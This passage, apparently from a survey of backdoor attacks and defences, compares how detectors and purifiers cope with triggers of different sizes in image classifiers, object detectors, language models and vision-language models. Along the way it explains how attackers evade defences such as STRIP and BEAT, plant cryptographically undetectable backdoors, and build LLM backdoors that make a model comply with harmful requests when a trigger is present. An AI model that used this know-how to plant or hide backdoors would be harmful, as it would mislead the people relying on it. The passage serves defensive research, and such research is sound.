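A larger trigger more clearly helps an attacker who knows which defence is in use. To evade STRIP, the benchmark's researchers retrained the model on faint copies of the trigger with their true labels, so that the trigger would stop working once STRIP had blended it. With a 6×6 trigger, this cut STRIP's detection rate by more than 85 points. The same kind of preparation raised the ASR by 80% against a purifier that passes each picture through an autoencoder. Preparing for the defence helped more with larger triggers, which the researchers attribute to the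 attacker's greater freedom in designing them.

NEO's improvement goes against the usual claim about large triggers. One possible reason is that a random block is more likely to touch a larger patch. In a 32×32 picture, a 3×3 block overlaps a 3×3 patch away from the edge in 25 of its 900 possible positions, while a 6×6 block overlaps a 6×6 patch in 121 of 729. If covering part of the patch is enough to disable it, NEO will find the larger one sooner. But in the benchmark, which allowed it 100 block placements instead of 400, NEO caught only 23% to 36% of the solid 3×3 triggers in seven of the eight attacks, well below the 76% to 100% that its developers reported.

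### Triggers that cover the whole picture

Overlays and warps are the largest triggers by area. To compare two newer detectors on them, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting the Unseen*, measured the AUROC of TeCo and SCALE-UP on three kinds of trigger:

| Detector | Patch | Overlay | Warp |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCo | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| SCALE-UP | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

TeCo was worse on the overlay than on the patch but best on the warp, and SCALE-UP was about equally good on all three. Area alone does not predict either detector's results. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of size, because an overlay differs from a patch in opacity and pattern too.

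On models without a backdoor, both detectors had an AUROC between 0.40 and 0.51, which is no better than guessing. This is expected because such models have not learned to respond to the trigger, but any input the detectors flag on them is a false alarm. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend checking the model for a backdoor first and using an input detector only if the check finds one.

### Checking the model instead of the input

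The best evidence that large triggers defeat a defence comes from tests of methods that search a model's weights for a trigger. In *CatchBackdoor*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2021) planted backdoors in models for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, using solid patches of six sizes as triggers and poisoning 5% of the training data each time. They compared their own method with Neural Cleanse and K-Arm, which both search for a small trigger.

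Each method produces a candidate trigger, which the researchers add to clean pictures to make 500 test examples. They count the model as backdoored if more than half of the examples get the same label. The percentages below are the share of test examples that got that label, not the share of models detected, and "missed" means a share under 50%. Each cell gives the result for digits first and CIFAR-10 second.

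| Patch | Share of the picture | Neural Cleanse | K-Arm | CatchBackdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 1.1% / 0.9% | 80.0% / 81.6% | 89.6% / 92.0% | 87.4% / 93.6% |
| 7×7 | 6.3% / 4.8% | 63.2% / 74.2% | 74.4% / 86.6% | 78.4% / 86.6% |
| 10×10 | 12.8% / 9.8% | missed / missed | 68.0% / 78.4% | 65.2% / 80.4% |
| 13×13 | 21.6% / 16.5% | missed / missed | missed / 66.0% | 60.2% / 74.2% |
| 18×18 | 41.3% / 31.6% | missed / missed | missed / missed | 57.8% / 72.8% |
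| 22×22 | 61.7% / 47.3% | missed / missed | missed / missed | 56.2% / 70.2% |

Neural Cleanse failed on triggers of 10×10 pixels and larger on both datasets. Its developers had detected triggers covering up to 18% of a digit, but here it missed one covering 12.8%. The limit therefore varies with the model and the test, even when the method and dataset are the same. K-Arm failed at 13×13 pixels on the digits and 18×18 on CIFAR-10.

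CatchBackdoor looks for the neurons that most affect the model's error and links the strongest in each layer into a path. It then alters the path repeatedly until it settles on the one that the backdoor uses. It works backwards from that path to a change in the picture, which can be any size because the method doesn't try to keep the trigger small. Jin and colleagues say the method is independent of trigger size, and it did detect every model in the table. But its score also fell each time the trigger grew, and on the digits it ended only six points above the 50% line.

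These results come from three methods that need the model's weights, and they cover much larger triggers than the tests of ZIP, TRIM and BDMAE. They apply to run-time defences only where those defences also assume that a trigger is small. There is no reason to expect the same collapse in a run-time defence that does not make this assumption.

Huang and colleagues' own method, BPROM, avoids that assumption and needs only the model's probabilities and a small set of clean pictures for the task. It tests whether the suspect model can learn a new task without any change to its weights. The defender shrinks pictures from another dataset, surrounds each with the same border, and adjusts the border by trial and error until the model sorts the new pictures as well as it can.

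A backdoored model should be worse at the new task. The trigger can push any picture into the attacker's class, so that class borders every other class inside the network, and the new classes no longer match the old ones neatly. On CIFAR-10 models, accuracy on the new task was 32.9% when the backdoor had one target class, 24.3% with two and 23.4% with three. To decide how low is suspicious, the defender trains about 20 small models, some with a backdoor and some without, and then trains another classifier to tell them apart.

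BPROM had an AUROC of 1.0 on CIFAR-10 for both a patch and an overlay, the smallest and largest kinds of trigger, so trigger size made no difference there. Huang and colleagues contrast BPROM with B3D and AEVA, two earlier black-box methods for checking models. They describe B3D as effective mainly against patches and suggest that AEVA may struggle with larger triggers.

BPROM detects backdoored models, but it does not detect or clean triggered pictures. A customer with no other model to switch to would still need a run-time defence.

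### A test that would settle the question

The patch results for run-time defences go up to 4.8% of the image, well short of the 25% at which the area limits in BDMAE and TRIM take effect. The only larger triggers tested are overlays and warps, which are also faint. A useful experiment would test solid patches covering, say, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of a photograph at least 224 pixels wide.

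It would also have to separate size from everything that changes along with it:

- Each size needs several networks, trained from different starting points. On a test set of 9,000 triggered pictures, an ASR of 5% has a sampling error of only about 0.2 points, so most of the uncertainty comes from differences between networks. Alternatively, one network could learn the same trigger at every size, which would remove the need to compare different networks.
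- The undefended ASR and clean accuracy should be nearly equal at every size, unlike the nine-point drop in clean accuracy in the TRIM tests.
- The patches should come in more than one colour or pattern, since Sun and colleagues found opposite trends for white and coloured ones.
- The defences should run with their published settings, and preferably the developers of each should check that it works as intended. In most of the comparisons above, the developers of one defence ran the others.

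Recovered accuracy matters most for the largest triggers, where removing the patch may leave too little of the sign to recognise. To show how much of the accuracy loss comes from the defence, the experiment should also test a network without a backdoor on the same pictures, with the stickers in place.

If the area limits matter as much as the designs suggest, TRIM's ASR should stay low up to a trigger area of about 25% and then jump. BDMAE should start leaving parts of the trigger in place at about the same size, while ZIP should get gradually worse from the start. If ASR stayed flat for all three, it would mean that the remnants of a large trigger seldom activate the backdoor, and that the concern about large triggers applies mainly to methods that search the weights.

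## Can protection be guaranteed up to a given trigger size?

A certificate is a proof that, for a given input, no trigger up to a stated size can change the defended model's answer. Unlike an experiment, which covers only the triggers that the researchers try, it holds whatever the trigger looks like, and even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

Most certificates for images come from work on adversarial patches, which are stickers designed to fool a model that has no backdoor. The proofs hold for any pixels inside the patch, so they also cover a trigger patch.

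### Two rounds of masking

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) hides parts of the picture and compares the model's answers, as NEO does, but chooses the masks so as to allow a proof. The defender sets the largest trigger size to guard against, then builds a set of masks in which at least one hides the whole trigger, wherever it is.

Suppose a picture is a strip of six pixels and the trigger is at most two pixels wide. Three masks are enough to ensure that at least one hides the whole trigger, wherever it is. Mask A hides pixels 1 to 3, mask B hides 3 to 5 and mask C hides 4 to 6.

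Now suppose a trigger covers pixels 1 and 2 of a stop sign. Only mask A hides all of it, so the model answers "stop" with mask A and "speed limit" with masks B and C. If all three answers had agreed, PatchCleanser would have returned that answer. Because they disagree, it runs a second round to test the minority answer. It keeps mask A in place and adds each of the three masks in turn. The trigger is hidden in all three copies, so the model answers "stop" each time, and PatchCleanser returns "stop".

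The second round also removes false minority answers. Suppose a larger set of masks leaves the trigger visible in one copy, and the model answers "yield". One of the second-round masks will hide the trigger, and the model will answer "stop". Because the second-round answers disagree, PatchCleanser discards "yield". If it discards every minority answer, it returns the majority answer.

The proof needs two conditions:

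1. At least one mask hides the whole trigger.
2. The model labels the clean picture correctly under every pair of masks.

If both conditions hold, at least one first-round answer is right, because one copy has no trigger. The second round rejects a wrong minority answer, because one of the second masks hides the trigger. It keeps a right minority answer, because the model still classifies the trigger-free copy correctly under every further mask. The argument doesn't depend on how the model was trained, so it also applies to a backdoored model.

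Checking the second condition requires a clean picture and its true label, so researchers check it on test sets. The share of test pictures that pass is the certified accuracy, a lower bound on recovered accuracy against any trigger of the chosen size. A defender cannot use it to tell whether a newly arrived picture is safe. *MRCert* (2026) addresses this gap and claims to be the first masking defence to certify recovery for pictures that already carry a patch when they reach a deployed model.

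### How the guarantee shrinks

A larger trigger needs larger masks, and the model must still recognise the object with two of them in place. Xiang and colleagues use 36 masks by default. On a 224×224 photograph, their formula gives masks 64 pixels wide for a 32×32 patch and 130 pixels wide for a 112×112 patch. The table shows their results on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, where the undefended model's clean accuracy was 84.8%.

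| Largest patch, as a share of the picture | Most of the picture that two masks can hide | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12% | 66.4% |
| 2% | 16% | 62.1% |
| 3% | 19% | 59.0% |
| 8% (64×64) | 32% | 46.1% |
| 25% (112×112) | 65% | 20.5% |

The guarantee weakens steadily as the patch grows. Clean accuracy barely drops, staying above 80% even with the masks for the 112×112 patch. The task matters as much as the patch, since certified accuracy for a patch covering 3% of the image was 95.3% on ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes.

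The defender has to guess the trigger's size in advance. If the guess is too low, the guarantee doesn't hold, and certified accuracy falls gradually as the guess increases. Accuracy also depends on the trigger's shape. In a test on 500 ImageNet pictures, certified accuracy was 68.2% for a square covering 1% of the picture, 49.8% for any rectangle of that area, and 45.8% for two separate 1% squares. No set of masks can protect against a trigger that covers the whole picture, such as an overlay or a warp.

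PatchCleanser needs only hard labels. A picture takes 36 queries if all the first-round labels agree, and each minority label can add 36 more.

PatchCleanser is still the standard for comparison. *CertMask* (2025) calls it the state of the art and tests its own masks on square patches covering up to 3% of the image. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends PatchCleanser's two rounds of masking to models that give an image several labels.

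### When the model cannot cope with masks

According to *CertMask*, the models in the PatchCleanser tests had extra training on images with pieces cut out. This training helps with the second condition, but a defender with black-box access cannot do it.

On traffic signs, training on masked pictures greatly increases the share of pictures that PatchCleanser can certify. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) tested two ordinary networks on GTSRB with a patch covering 2.4% of the picture. PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of the pictures before this training, and 53.5% and 60.0% after it. Against real adversarial patches, the ordinary networks were slightly less accurate with PatchCleanser than with no defence, and accuracy on one of them fell from 76.1% to 72.8%.

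Sun and colleagues ran PatchCleanser against backdoors when they tested BDMAE. They also built a variant that recovers more triggered pictures.

| Pictures | Version | Clean accuracy | Recovered accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Original | 89.9% | 43.9% | 55.0% |
| | Variant | 57.6% | 86.1% | 1.9% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | Original | 78.9% | 43.4% | 52.3% |
| | Variant | 52.1% | 78.0% | 0.1% |

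The original defence let through about half of the attacks. Sun and colleagues blame noisy predictions in the second round, where one wrong prediction is enough to discard the right label. The defence then returns the majority label, which is usually the attacker's. If the model classified each masked copy correctly 98% of the time, independently, it would classify all 36 copies correctly only 48% of the time. On ImageNet, the variant recovers the right label for more triggered images than BDMAE does, but it misclassifies nearly half of the clean ones.

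Sample-specific triggers also break the first condition, because they often consist of several fragments that no single mask covers. On CIFAR-10, their attack success rate was 73.8% with the original and 26.3% with the variant. These failures don't contradict the theorem, which applies only when both conditions hold.

### Averaging over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing can give a guarantee for triggers that cover the whole picture. The defender adds different random noise to each of many copies of the picture and averages the model's answers. If two pictures differ only slightly, their noisy copies look much the same, so the two averages must be close.

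"Slightly" here refers to a distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. For a 32×32 grey picture with brightness from 0 to 1, a 3×3 patch that changes each pixel by 0.5 has a distance of √(9 × 0.25) = 1.5. An overlay that changes all 1,024 pixels by 0.1 has a distance of 3.2, close to the 3.5 of a 7×7 patch that changes each pixel by 0.5. The distance therefore depends on both the trigger's size and its opacity.

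Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved a guarantee of this kind for a model that may come from an attacker. If the model's answers lie between −1 and 1 and the noise has standard deviation σ, then

change in the averaged answer ≤ 3.8 × distance / σ

This formula requires σ to be about 5.8 to stop the 3×3 patch from turning an answer of 1 into a negative one. A sharper calculation reduces the formula's loose constant to about 0.8, but σ would still have to be 1.2. That is more than the whole range from black to white, so the noise would obscure the picture. The guarantee is useful only for much smaller changes.

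The formula makes no assumptions about the model or the task, but keeping the averaged answers accurate does require assumptions. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the correct answer changes gradually as the input changes, and that inputs are spread evenly over some region. The extra error is then at most 2Lσ√d, where L is the fastest rate at which the correct answer changes and d is the number of values in the input. Traffic signs fit the first assumption badly, since a few pixels can separate a 3 from an 8. A defender with labelled examples can measure how much accuracy remains after adding the noise.

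The procedure needs only queries to the model. The number of queries doesn't depend on the size of the input, but it can still be large. By the paper's formula, estimating the average to within 0.1 with 99% confidence takes about 1,060 queries per input, and estimating it to within 0.01 takes about 106,000.

An attacker who knows σ can plant a backdoor with a larger trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues reply that a defender should be able to notice such large changes by other means, but this again depends on someone or something checking the inputs.

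Other certificates add noise during training as well, so someone who buys a finished model can't use them. Two of these, *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) and *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026), cover an attacker who alters both the training data and the test input. By contrast, *RPP* (2026), a detector for poisoned samples, is guaranteed under its assumptions to catch any sample whose trigger exceeds a minimum size, measured by the same kind of distance.

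### Backdoors that queries cannot reveal

A defender can't reliably avoid this trouble by testing the model thoroughly and treating inputs only if it has a backdoor, because Goldwasser and colleagues proved in the same 2022 paper that such tests can completely fail to detect one.

The construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone can check the signature with a public key, but nobody can forge one without the secret key. The attacker adds a signature check that runs alongside an ordinary classifier. The check reads one part of the input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the attacker's chosen answer, and otherwise it gives its usual one. In the paper's example, a bank buys a model that approves loans, and the seller can get any application approved by changing a few minor digits,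 such as the last digits of the amount.

No efficient algorithm that can only query the clean and backdoored models will find an input on which their outputs differ. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography needs the same assumption. Black-box checking therefore cannot, in general, show that a model is clean. Collecting triggered inputs doesn't help much, because each signature is valid only for its own message. For the same reason, NEO's confirmation step, which pastes a suspected trigger onto other pictures, would find nothing.

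When a backdoor's trigger is a digital signature, noise that alters part of the signature makes it invalid, so smoothing could disable the backdoor even if no test can find it. But Goldwasser and colleagues note that an attacker can add error correction so that the trigger still works under noise much smaller than itself.

They also describe a backdoor, for certain simple networks, that stays hidden from a defender who has the weights and the training data. To plant it, the attacker tampers only with the random numbers used in training. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) built one of these backdoors but did not test the smoothing defence on it, so it does not measure how much noise the defence would need.

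Attackers who can only add poisoned data to the training set can't achieve this kind of secrecy. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that a model trained on poisoned data learns the rule that sets off the backdoor, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could learn the rule by running the same training. The result assumes the defender has the weights and representative triggered inputs, so it offers little to a customer with black-box access.

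### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Smoothing can also fail when the attacker built the model, because it assumes that the model answers correctly for most inputs near the one in question. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, give the example of a tax office that buys a fraud detector whose seller keeps a secret list of favoured people. The seller can corrupt the answers for every input close to a favoured person's tax return, and averaging over those inputs gives the same wrong answer.

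One proposed defence queries the model far from the suspicious input. Like washing one's hands, which removes germs without first checking for them, it doesn't need to detect a backdoor first. The idea comes from 1980s work on correcting faulty programs, and it relies on the correct answers following a known kind of rule.

Suppose the correct answer is 3x + 1, but a backdoor makes the model return 100 at x = 9. The defender queries the model at two random points, such as 2 and 5, and gets 7 and 16. The line through those answers gives the correct value, 28, at x = 9. When the input has many values, the defender picks two random points on a straight line through the suspicious input, chosen so that each point alone looks like an ordinary random input. A model that is accurate on ordinary inputs will probably answer both correctly, whatever the attacker did at the suspicious one. The defender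 repeats this several times and takes the median of the results.

This version uses only queries, and their number doesn't grow with the size of the input. It also puts no limit on the size of the trigger. All its assumptions concern the task and the model's ordinary accuracy:

- The correct answers are close to a linear function, or in another version to a polynomial.
- Inputs are spread evenly over a known region without holes or dents.
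- The model is very accurate on most ordinary inputs, which the defender can check with a few labelled examples.

The third requirement is hard to meet because extending the line magnifies small errors. For the linear version, the model's usual error must be 20n times smaller than the error the defender will accept, where n is the number of input values. A 32×32 colour picture has 3,072 values, so the factor is 61,440. A refined version magnifies errors less but needs some labelled examples. Another version also needs labelled examples, and it produces a whole clean model for tasks such as those a shallow decision tree can solve.

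Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such methods could one day work on real models. They also prove that the task must have some structure for these methods to help. If the correct answers follow no pattern, querying the suspect model is no more useful than collecting labelled examples, and the defender might as well train a new model.

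## Do the findings carry over to object detectors, language models and vision-language models?

Almost all the defences so far protect classifiers, which give each input one label from a fixed list, and many work by altering the input and checking whether the label changes. An object detector instead returns a list of boxes, and a language model's text can differ between runs on the same prompt, so defenders of these models need another way to decide whether an answer has changed. Trigger size also needs a different definition for text, which has no pixels.

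### Object detectors

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a label and a confidence score. A backdoor can make it mislabel objects, miss them, or draw boxes where there is nothing. A car with a backdoored detector might miss a pedestrian whose jacket carries the trigger.

Zeng, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *ODPure*, describe a defence that needs only the detector's boxes and scores. Like TeCo, it relies on triggers resisting some kinds of corruption much better than others. ODPure works in four steps:

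1. It makes 45 copies of the picture, using 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at three strengths each.
2. A public image-restoration model repairs each copy.
3. The detector processes all 45 copies, and ODPure pools the boxes.
4. ODPure groups boxes that share a name and lie in nearly the same place. It discards groups of fewer than ten boxes and keeps the most confident box from each of the others.

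ODPure needs only ten boxes from 45 copies to keep a detection, far fewer than a majority. If the trigger hides a pedestrian in 30 copies, the boxes from the other 15 are enough to restore the pedestrian. But a false box stays if the trigger still works in ten copies. ODPure also groups the boxes for each name separately, so it could report one object twice, once under its true name and once under the attacker's.

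Zeng and colleagues tested two detectors on two datasets. Without a defence, the ASR ranged from 50% to 100%. The table shows the range of ASRs with ODPure for a chessboard pattern and for two triggers they chose because they might survive the defence.

| What the backdoor does | Chessboard | Poké Ball sticker | Plain white patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives objects the wrong name | 1.5% to 17.4% | 19.8% to 46.0% | 52.9% to 72.6% |
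| Makes objects disappear | 18.9% to 28.0% | 17.8% to 35.1% | 24.4% to 56.4% |
| Adds false objects | 0% | 6.7% to 29.2% | 37.0% to 57.0% |

The white patch is the hardest to remove. Zeng and colleagues suggest that it has little fine detail for the corruptions to destroy, so the restoration model may treat what is left as part of the scene. The largest cut in this trigger's ASR in their results is about 56%, from 86.6% to 38.5%, although they write that ODPure cuts it by over 60%.

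The experiments did not compare different sizes of the same trigger within one attack. The chessboard measured 29×29 pixels for the wrong-name and disappearance attacks and 15×15 for the false objects, while the other two triggers were always 15×15. Only the last row of the table compares triggers of equal size, and there, changing only the pattern raised the ASR from 0% to between 37% and 57%. In the other two rows, the white patch had about a quarter of the chessboard's area and was mostly harder to remove. Even the largest trigger covers only about 0.3% of a 640×480 photograph.

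A detector has to find every object in the picture, so a purifier that loses detail harms it more than it would a classifier. Mean average precision (mAP) measures how well a detector finds, names and locates objects. On COCO, a standard set of everyday scenes, the wrong-name backdoor cut one detector's mAP from 52.8% to 0.4% when the trigger was present. ODPure restored it to 52.0%, with an ASR of 1.5%. ZIP lowered the ASR almost as far, to 2.8%, but restored the mAP to only 30.6%.

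ODPure takes about 15 seconds per picture, during which a car at 50 km/h travels more than 200 metres. Most of that time is spent restoring the 45 copies, and the benefit of using so many varies by dataset. Against the disappearance attack on COCO, the ASR was 30.0% with a single copy using the most effective corruption, a moderate blur, and 25.4% with all 45. On the other dataset, the figures were 37.4% and 20.8%. A defender without triggered examples wouldn't know which single corruption to choose.

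### Adding worked examples to the prompt

A company that uses a language model through a web service can often only send and receive text. In *Test-time Backdoor Mitigation for Black-Box Large Language Models with Defensive Demonstrations*, Mo, Xu and colleagues (2023) propose adding clean worked examples to every prompt. For example, a company might use a model to sort film reviews into positive and negative, and a backdoor might make the model answer "positive" whenever a review contains the nonsense word "cf". The company's software would put a few correctly labelled reviews before each new one. The trigger stays in the prompt, but the model may follow the examples instead of the backdoor, because language models can pick up a task from examples.

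Mo and colleagues planted backdoors in Llama 2 7B, an openly available model, by poisoning 10% of its training examples for each task. They used four kinds of trigger. As a defence, they gave the model five examples per class, which were either random, similar to the new input, or accompanied by a ChatGPT-written reason for each label. The examples with reasons worked best overall. The table shows the ASR without a defence and with these examples.

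| Trigger | Film reviews, 2 classes | Tweets, 4 emotions | Questions, 6 types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare nonsense word | 99.1% → 10.3% | 30.6% → 6.0% | 99.2% → 12.0% |
| Fixed short sentence | 99.0% → 52.9% | 40.2% → 6.3% | 100% → 0.2% |
| Biblical style | 69.1% → 27.6% | 75.7% → 23.3% | 52.3% → 0% |
| Rare sentence structure | 100% → 40.5% | 90.9% → 23.1% | 100% → 0.2% |

Clean accuracy stayed within a point of its original value on the film reviews but fell by 5 to 9 points on the other two tasks. With two classes, a review that avoids the attacker's label gets the right one, so the model correctly classified only about 47% of the reviews that contained the trigger sentence. With four or six classes, inputs can still get other wrong labels even when the ASR is low, and Mo and colleagues did not report accuracy on inputs containing the trigger.

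The model had learned its backdoor from prompts without examples, so part of the improvement may come from the prompt differing from the poisoned training data. An attacker could include examples during training. Mo and colleagues trained a model this way to see how it affected clean accuracy, but did not report its ASR.

The attacker can also hide the trigger in the instruction that comes with the input. Mo and colleagues tested six such triggers on another model, Flan-T5-large, with one worked example per class. After the defence, the attack success rate ranged from 0.2% to 41%, depending on the trigger and task.

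The defence was weakest when the model wrote free text. One attack made Llama 2 7B write negatively about a chosen subject, so the subject was the trigger. The share of negative answers about Joe Biden rose from 1% in a clean model to 49% in the backdoored one, and the best set of examples lowered it only to 35%. For the company OpenAI, the share rose from 6% to 81%, and the best result was 55%. The defence undid at most about a third of the attack's effect, though Mo and colleagues call the reduction satisfactory.

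Worked examples also require the defender to know the task and have clean data for it. In a later version of the paper, Mo and colleagues tested a method that needs neither. The model checks its first answer and corrects it if necessary. On film reviews, this method cut the ASR of five attacks on Llama 3 8B from at least 95% to between 1% and 38%, and clean accuracy fell by at most about one point. The method takes a second query for every input.

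### Testing whether the model still refuses

Some backdoors make a model comply with any harmful request when the prompt contains the trigger, but refuse such requests otherwise. The output the attacker wants depends on the request, so a defender can't look for one particular output.

*Probe before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces BEAT, a detector that puts a harmful request the model reliably refuses, called the probe, in front of each user's prompt. The model should still refuse the probe if the prompt is clean, but it tends to comply if the prompt contains the trigger.

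BEAT samples ten answers to the probe alone and ten to the probe followed by the user's prompt. It can store the first set. It needs only the first ten words of each answer, because a refusal usually comes at the start. A public language model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. BEAT then pairs the two sets of answers so that the average distance within the pairs is as small as possible, and flags the prompt if that average is above a threshold. Suppose the stored answers are all refusals, two refusals are 0.1 apart, and a refusal and a compliant answer are 0.9 apart. If all ten new answers are refusals, the average is 0.1. If eight are compliant, it is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74.

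Yi and colleagues tested the BEAT detector on eight backdoors, three of them in several models, including GPT-3.5-turbo, which they could access only through its web service. BEAT's average AUROC was 0.996, while none of the three rival detectors averaged above 0.96 on any group of tests. BEAT adds one short query per prompt, and sampling ten answers together took 0.67 seconds on Llama 3.1 8B.

An attacker who knows the probe can train the model to keep refusing it even when the trigger is present, which cut BEAT's AUROC to 0.43. Yi and colleagues reply that the defender can keep the probe secret and change it at random. A model that begins with a refusal and then complies also defeated BEAT (AUROC 0.47), but lengthening the samples from 10 to 50 words raised the AUROC to 0.96. There is no reason to expect BEAT to detect backdoors that don't affect refusals, such as the one that steers opinions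 about a company.

### What takes the place of trigger size in text

A text trigger usually only adds words, so a defender can delete even a long one and keep the whole request. The main exceptions are triggers that rewrite the sentence, for example in a biblical style. In an image, a poster on a stop sign hides part of the sign, and removing the poster's pixels doesn't recover what it covered.

For text triggers, the equivalent of size could be the number of words, their rarity or their spread through the prompt. Few experiments vary one of these while keeping the others fixed.

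Yi and colleagues came close to testing the effect of trigger length. Their triggers were the single word "SUDO", a phrase of three Latin-sounding words, and a 33-word passage of Shakespeare. The table shows each detector's AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B with one set of harmful requests.

| Detector | How it works | 1 word | 3 words | 33 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONION | Removes each word in turn and checks whether the text becomes more fluent | 0.670 | 0.933 | 0.952 |
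| Deletion | Removes each word in turn and checks whether the model's answer changes | 0.921 | 0.761 | 0.734 |
| Paraphrase | Translates the prompt into German and back and checks whether the answer changes | 0.862 | 0.770 | 0.993 |
| BEAT | Checks whether the model still refuses the probe | 0.998 | 0.998 | 1.000 |

On GPT-3.5-turbo, the AUROC of deletion rose with trigger length, from 0.858 to 0.980. A fall would be expected, because the trigger words left after deletion may still activate the backdoor, just as part of a large patch may survive a mask. The triggers also differ in vocabulary, so the table doesn't show the effect of length alone.

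Trigger length had no consistent effect on the worked-example defence either. In tests by Mo and colleagues, the attack success rate after the defence was higher for the short sentence than for the single rare word on film reviews, about equal on tweets, and lower on questions.

The evidence about rarity is better, at least for ONION. Yi and colleagues tested it on five triggers, each a single unbroken string. ONION measures fluency with a small separate model and never queries the backdoored one, so differences in its results come from the wording of the triggers. Its AUROC was 0.995 for a string of digits and symbols and 0.660 for "GlobalWarmingIsReal!". BEAT's AUROC was at least 0.991 on all five triggers.

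The nearest test of a spread-out trigger uses a sentence structure rather than particular words, much as an overlay covers a whole picture. BEAT's AUROC fell to 0.937, or 0.965 with three probes, while the best rival scored 0.758. Yi and colleagues had expected this trigger to be harder to detect, since adding a probe can change the structure of the text. Triggers scattered in pieces through a prompt have had less attention. *ToxScreen* (2026) points out that one method for extracting poisoned examples from a model's weights assumes a single fixed phrase at the start of the prompt and doesn't extend to scattered triggers.

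How much of the trigger the backdoor needs also matters. In the earlier experiment with the phrase "tell me seriously", the word "seriously" alone activated the backdoor only about a fifth of the time. A defence that removes one word could stop that backdoor, even if the phrase were longer.

### Using signals from the model's operator

Some later detectors use more than the text of the answer. *DualSentinel* (2026) assumes that the service returns the probabilities of the 20 most likely next tokens (words or parts of words). *SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026), the most promising of the later methods, needs records that only the operator of the service has.

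Many services speed up a large model by having a small "draft" model propose the next few tokens, which the large model then accepts or rejects. SpecGuard records the share of proposed tokens that the large model accepts. A clean draft model doesn't have the backdoor, so this share usually drops when a trigger changes the large model's answer.

The chance that the large model accepts a token is the overlap between the two models' predictions. Suppose the draft model gives "stop" a probability of 0.8 and "yield" 0.2, while the large model gives them 0.7 and 0.3. The overlap is 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9. If a trigger makes the large model predict "speed" with a probability of 0.95 and "stop" with 0.05, the overlap is only 0.05. Wen and colleagues prove that

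drop in acceptance ≥ D − 2d

where D is the distance between the large model's clean and triggered predictions and d is the distance between the clean large model and the draft model. Distance here means 1 minus the overlap. In the example, D is 0.95 and d is 0.1, so the drop must be at least 0.75, and it is actually 0.85. If the draft model were so poor that d was 0.5, the formula would guarantee nothing.

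According to the formula, an attacker who lowers D to avoid detection also makes the trigger change the model's answers less. Wen and colleagues report strong detection for word, sentence-structure, context and instruction triggers, on models with up to 32 billion parameters. SpecGuard also works when the trigger is in a system prompt or a retrieved document that the user never sees. It adds almost no computation if the service already uses a draft model, but customers can't run SpecGuard themselves.

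### Vision-language models

A vision-language model describes pictures or answers questions about them. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, an image encoder turns the picture into numbers, and a small adapter converts these into input for a language model, which writes the answer. People often fine-tune only the adapter, so an attacker can plant the backdoor there.

In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared their method, OrthoPurify, with two test-time defences, PurMM and CleanSight, on 512 COCO pictures. They tested two attacks, BadNet and TrojVLM, that both used a patch as the trigger. BadNet made the model write the attacker's phrase in place of the caption, while TrojVLM made it insert the phrase at a random point in an otherwise normal caption.

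| Defence | ASR, BadNet | ASR, TrojVLM | Seconds per query | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 100% | 1.5 | – |
| PurMM | 0% | 50.0% | 4.7 | Attention inside the model |
| CleanSight | 0% | 11.7% | 2.2 | Attention inside the model, 200 calibration examples |
| OrthoPurify | 0% | 0% | 1.5 | Adapter weights from before and after fine-tuning, 64 clean examples |

PurMM and CleanSight find and suppress the trigger using attention scores, which measure how much the model draws on each part of its input. Yang, Zhou and colleagues suggest that these scores look less unusual when most of the caption is normal. If so, the trigger was harder to remove because of the form of the attacker's answer, not the size of the patch. The comparison covers only two attacks on one model, and the developers of OrthoPurify ran it using the competing methods' published code and default settings.

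OrthoPurify edits the weights once, before deployment. It subtracts the original adapter weights from the suspect ones to find what fine-tuning changed, then fine-tunes the original adapter for eight steps on the clean examples to get a harmless change for comparison. It splits both changes into their main directions and removes any direction in the suspect change that is more than 50° from the harmless ones. As a simplified example, if harmless training changes only the first of two numbers and the suspect change is (3, 2), OrthoPurify leaves (3, 0).

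The edit took about 50 seconds and reduced the ASR to 0% in all 24 main tests, which covered two models, two tasks and six attacks. The attacks included patches, a whole-picture overlay and a warp, so the trigger's area made no difference. However, the edit lowered a clean LLaVA model's score on visual questions from 71.0 to 66.9. When an attacker trained the adapter to stay close to harmless directions, the ASR stayed above 91% at the 50° setting for most strengths of that training. Lowering the setting to 20° stopped the attack, but a defender would have to know to do so.

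None of these three defences works with black-box access. A customer could still purify a picture before sending it, but this could remove small print or a distant object needed to answer a question about the picture, much as ZIP removed objects that the detector needed.

### When there is no fixed list of answers

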